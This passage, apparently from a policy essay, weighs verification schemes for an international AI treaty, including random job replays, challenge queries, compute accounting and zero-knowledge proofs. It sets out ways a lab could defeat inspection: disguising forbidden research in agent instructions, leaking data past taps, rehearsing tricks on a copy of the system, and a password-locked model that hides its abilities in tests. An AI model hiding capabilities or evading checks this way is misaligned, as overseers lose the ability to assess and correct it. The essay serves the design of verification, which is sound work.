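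The random draw is a poor way to follow up a tip about one project. The inspector could therefore also have a few challenge queries, perhaps three a year, which it could write at any time and aim at any record. The neutral reviewer would check these too. If each side were expected under the treaty to use all its challenge queries every year, asking one would be less of an accusation than requesting a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

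Most of these parts have precedents, but the combination is untested:

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Fix the records first, then open a random sample | Shavit, Cankaya, Harack and colleagues |
| Open machinery with secret tests | Harack and colleagues |
| Agreed topics with secret wording | Rinberg's auditor-in-a-box |
| A random sample with a cap on what inspectors see | Random selective access in the chemical weapons treaty |
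| Challenge queries | Challenge inspections in the same treaty |
| Joint draw of queries, delayed publication and a yearly reserve | Suggested here by combining the parts above |

If the lab sees the queries before they run, it can object to one that would expose a secret, but the inspector can't safely use those queries again. Publishing the queries a year after they run lets the inspector reuse them in the meantime, but the lab can't object to an abusive query until the damage is done.

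### Work that leaves no record

A random draw can reveal only what is in the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking declared work from showing that no undeclared work took place. Random draws work well for checking declared work, but to show that there was no undeclared work, inspectors have to account for the use of every known data centre and look for hidden ones.

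*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the lab shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. The method works better for large projects than for small ones. A centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the register accounts for 99% of them, the missing 2,400 are enough to run twelve clusters of eight chips all day. One such cluster can be enough for an important innovation.

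Cankaya suggests a further check on the machines themselves, in which the inspector fills a pod's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If a hidden program were taking up memory, the pod wouldn't have room for all the data and would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes measurably longer. Filling the fast memory would take tens of minutes and filling the slower drives hours, so the lab would lose some working time. Researchers have not yet shown that this method can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's.

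A lab could also send data past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya doesn't think inspectors can block such channels completely, but thinks they can realistically limit them to less than about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, it would take a long time to send a large model out of a pod, but a short description of a successful experiment could get out in seconds.

### Records written to mislead

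Committing early stops a lab from changing its records after the draw but not from planning its lies in advance. A lab could disguise forbidden research as safety testing in every instruction it gives its AI agents. The tap would accurately record those instructions. The replay would confirm that the agents received them and show what the computers did, but it would not show why the lab wanted it done.

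The lab might also design code and data to pass a partial replay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such tricks among the main unsolved research problems. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that performs poorly until someone enters a secret password. It could hide its abilities in every test, and they are unsure whether even skilled inspectors with full access would notice.

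The best defence may be to keep the records and test them again later. Cankaya points out that a lab can't easily prepare for software that doesn't exist yet. A cover story that fools this year's AI reviewer may not fool the next one, and the lab can't revise it in the meantime. The threat of later detection is weak against a state that expects to gain a decisive lead before the records are retested.

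Keeping the records would put customers' data and the lab's most valuable methods where a thief might reach them. Anthropic's business customers objected to 30 days of storage, and a treaty might require years. The lab could keep only what it needs to reproduce the traffic, but that would still include customers' prompts.

### What repeated inspections teach the host

The lab learns more about what the inspector tends to ask from each round of published queries. After ten inspections, the lab would have seen about 65% of the pool of 200 if the inspector returned used queries to it, and the pool would be empty if the inspector discarded them. The inspector could write new queries, but the same team would probably keep asking about the same weaknesses, and the lab could learn the pattern without knowing the exact questions. Queries from several teams working separately would be harder to predict.

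The lab can also practice its tricks beforehand. Cankaya assumes that a state would build a copy of the whole verification system, test its tricks on the copy in secret, and use only those that worked reliably. Inspectors therefore couldn't count on catching clumsy first attempts. They could still change the software, the queries and the draw, but the lab's copy would include all the fixed equipment.

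### Cost

Re-executing 1,000 of 100,000 similar jobs takes about 1% of the original computing power if the replay is as efficient as the original. Cankaya expects the whole system would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically acceptable.

A lab that didn't want the inspector's computers to touch its data could use zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that a declared model produced a given answer without revealing the model's weights. With one published method, a chip takes about 13 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. In Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips, 100 dedicated chips could produce the 11,000 daily proofs. If the model were 100 times larger, it would take 1,000 chips. But the published methods check slightly simplified arithmetic, not the exact rounding of real AI chips. The inspector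 would also still need a way to judge whether the answer broke a rule.

Training runs would be harder to monitor than ordinary answers, because the chips exchange far more data with one another during training. Inspectors might have to monitor the perimeter of an entire cluster or else tap its fastest internal links, and engineers have not yet shown that tapping those links is practical at scale. This is a serious gap for a treaty on automated research, because the agents' most important experiments may be training runs.

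Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work could make such systems ready for use in data centres. A treaty that couldn't wait could begin with commitments to the lab's own job logs, code and messages. The lab would hash each new entry and send the inspector the hashes every hour, which needs no new hardware. The lab could still write false entries, but it would have to invent them within the hour and keep them consistent with everything it had already committed to.
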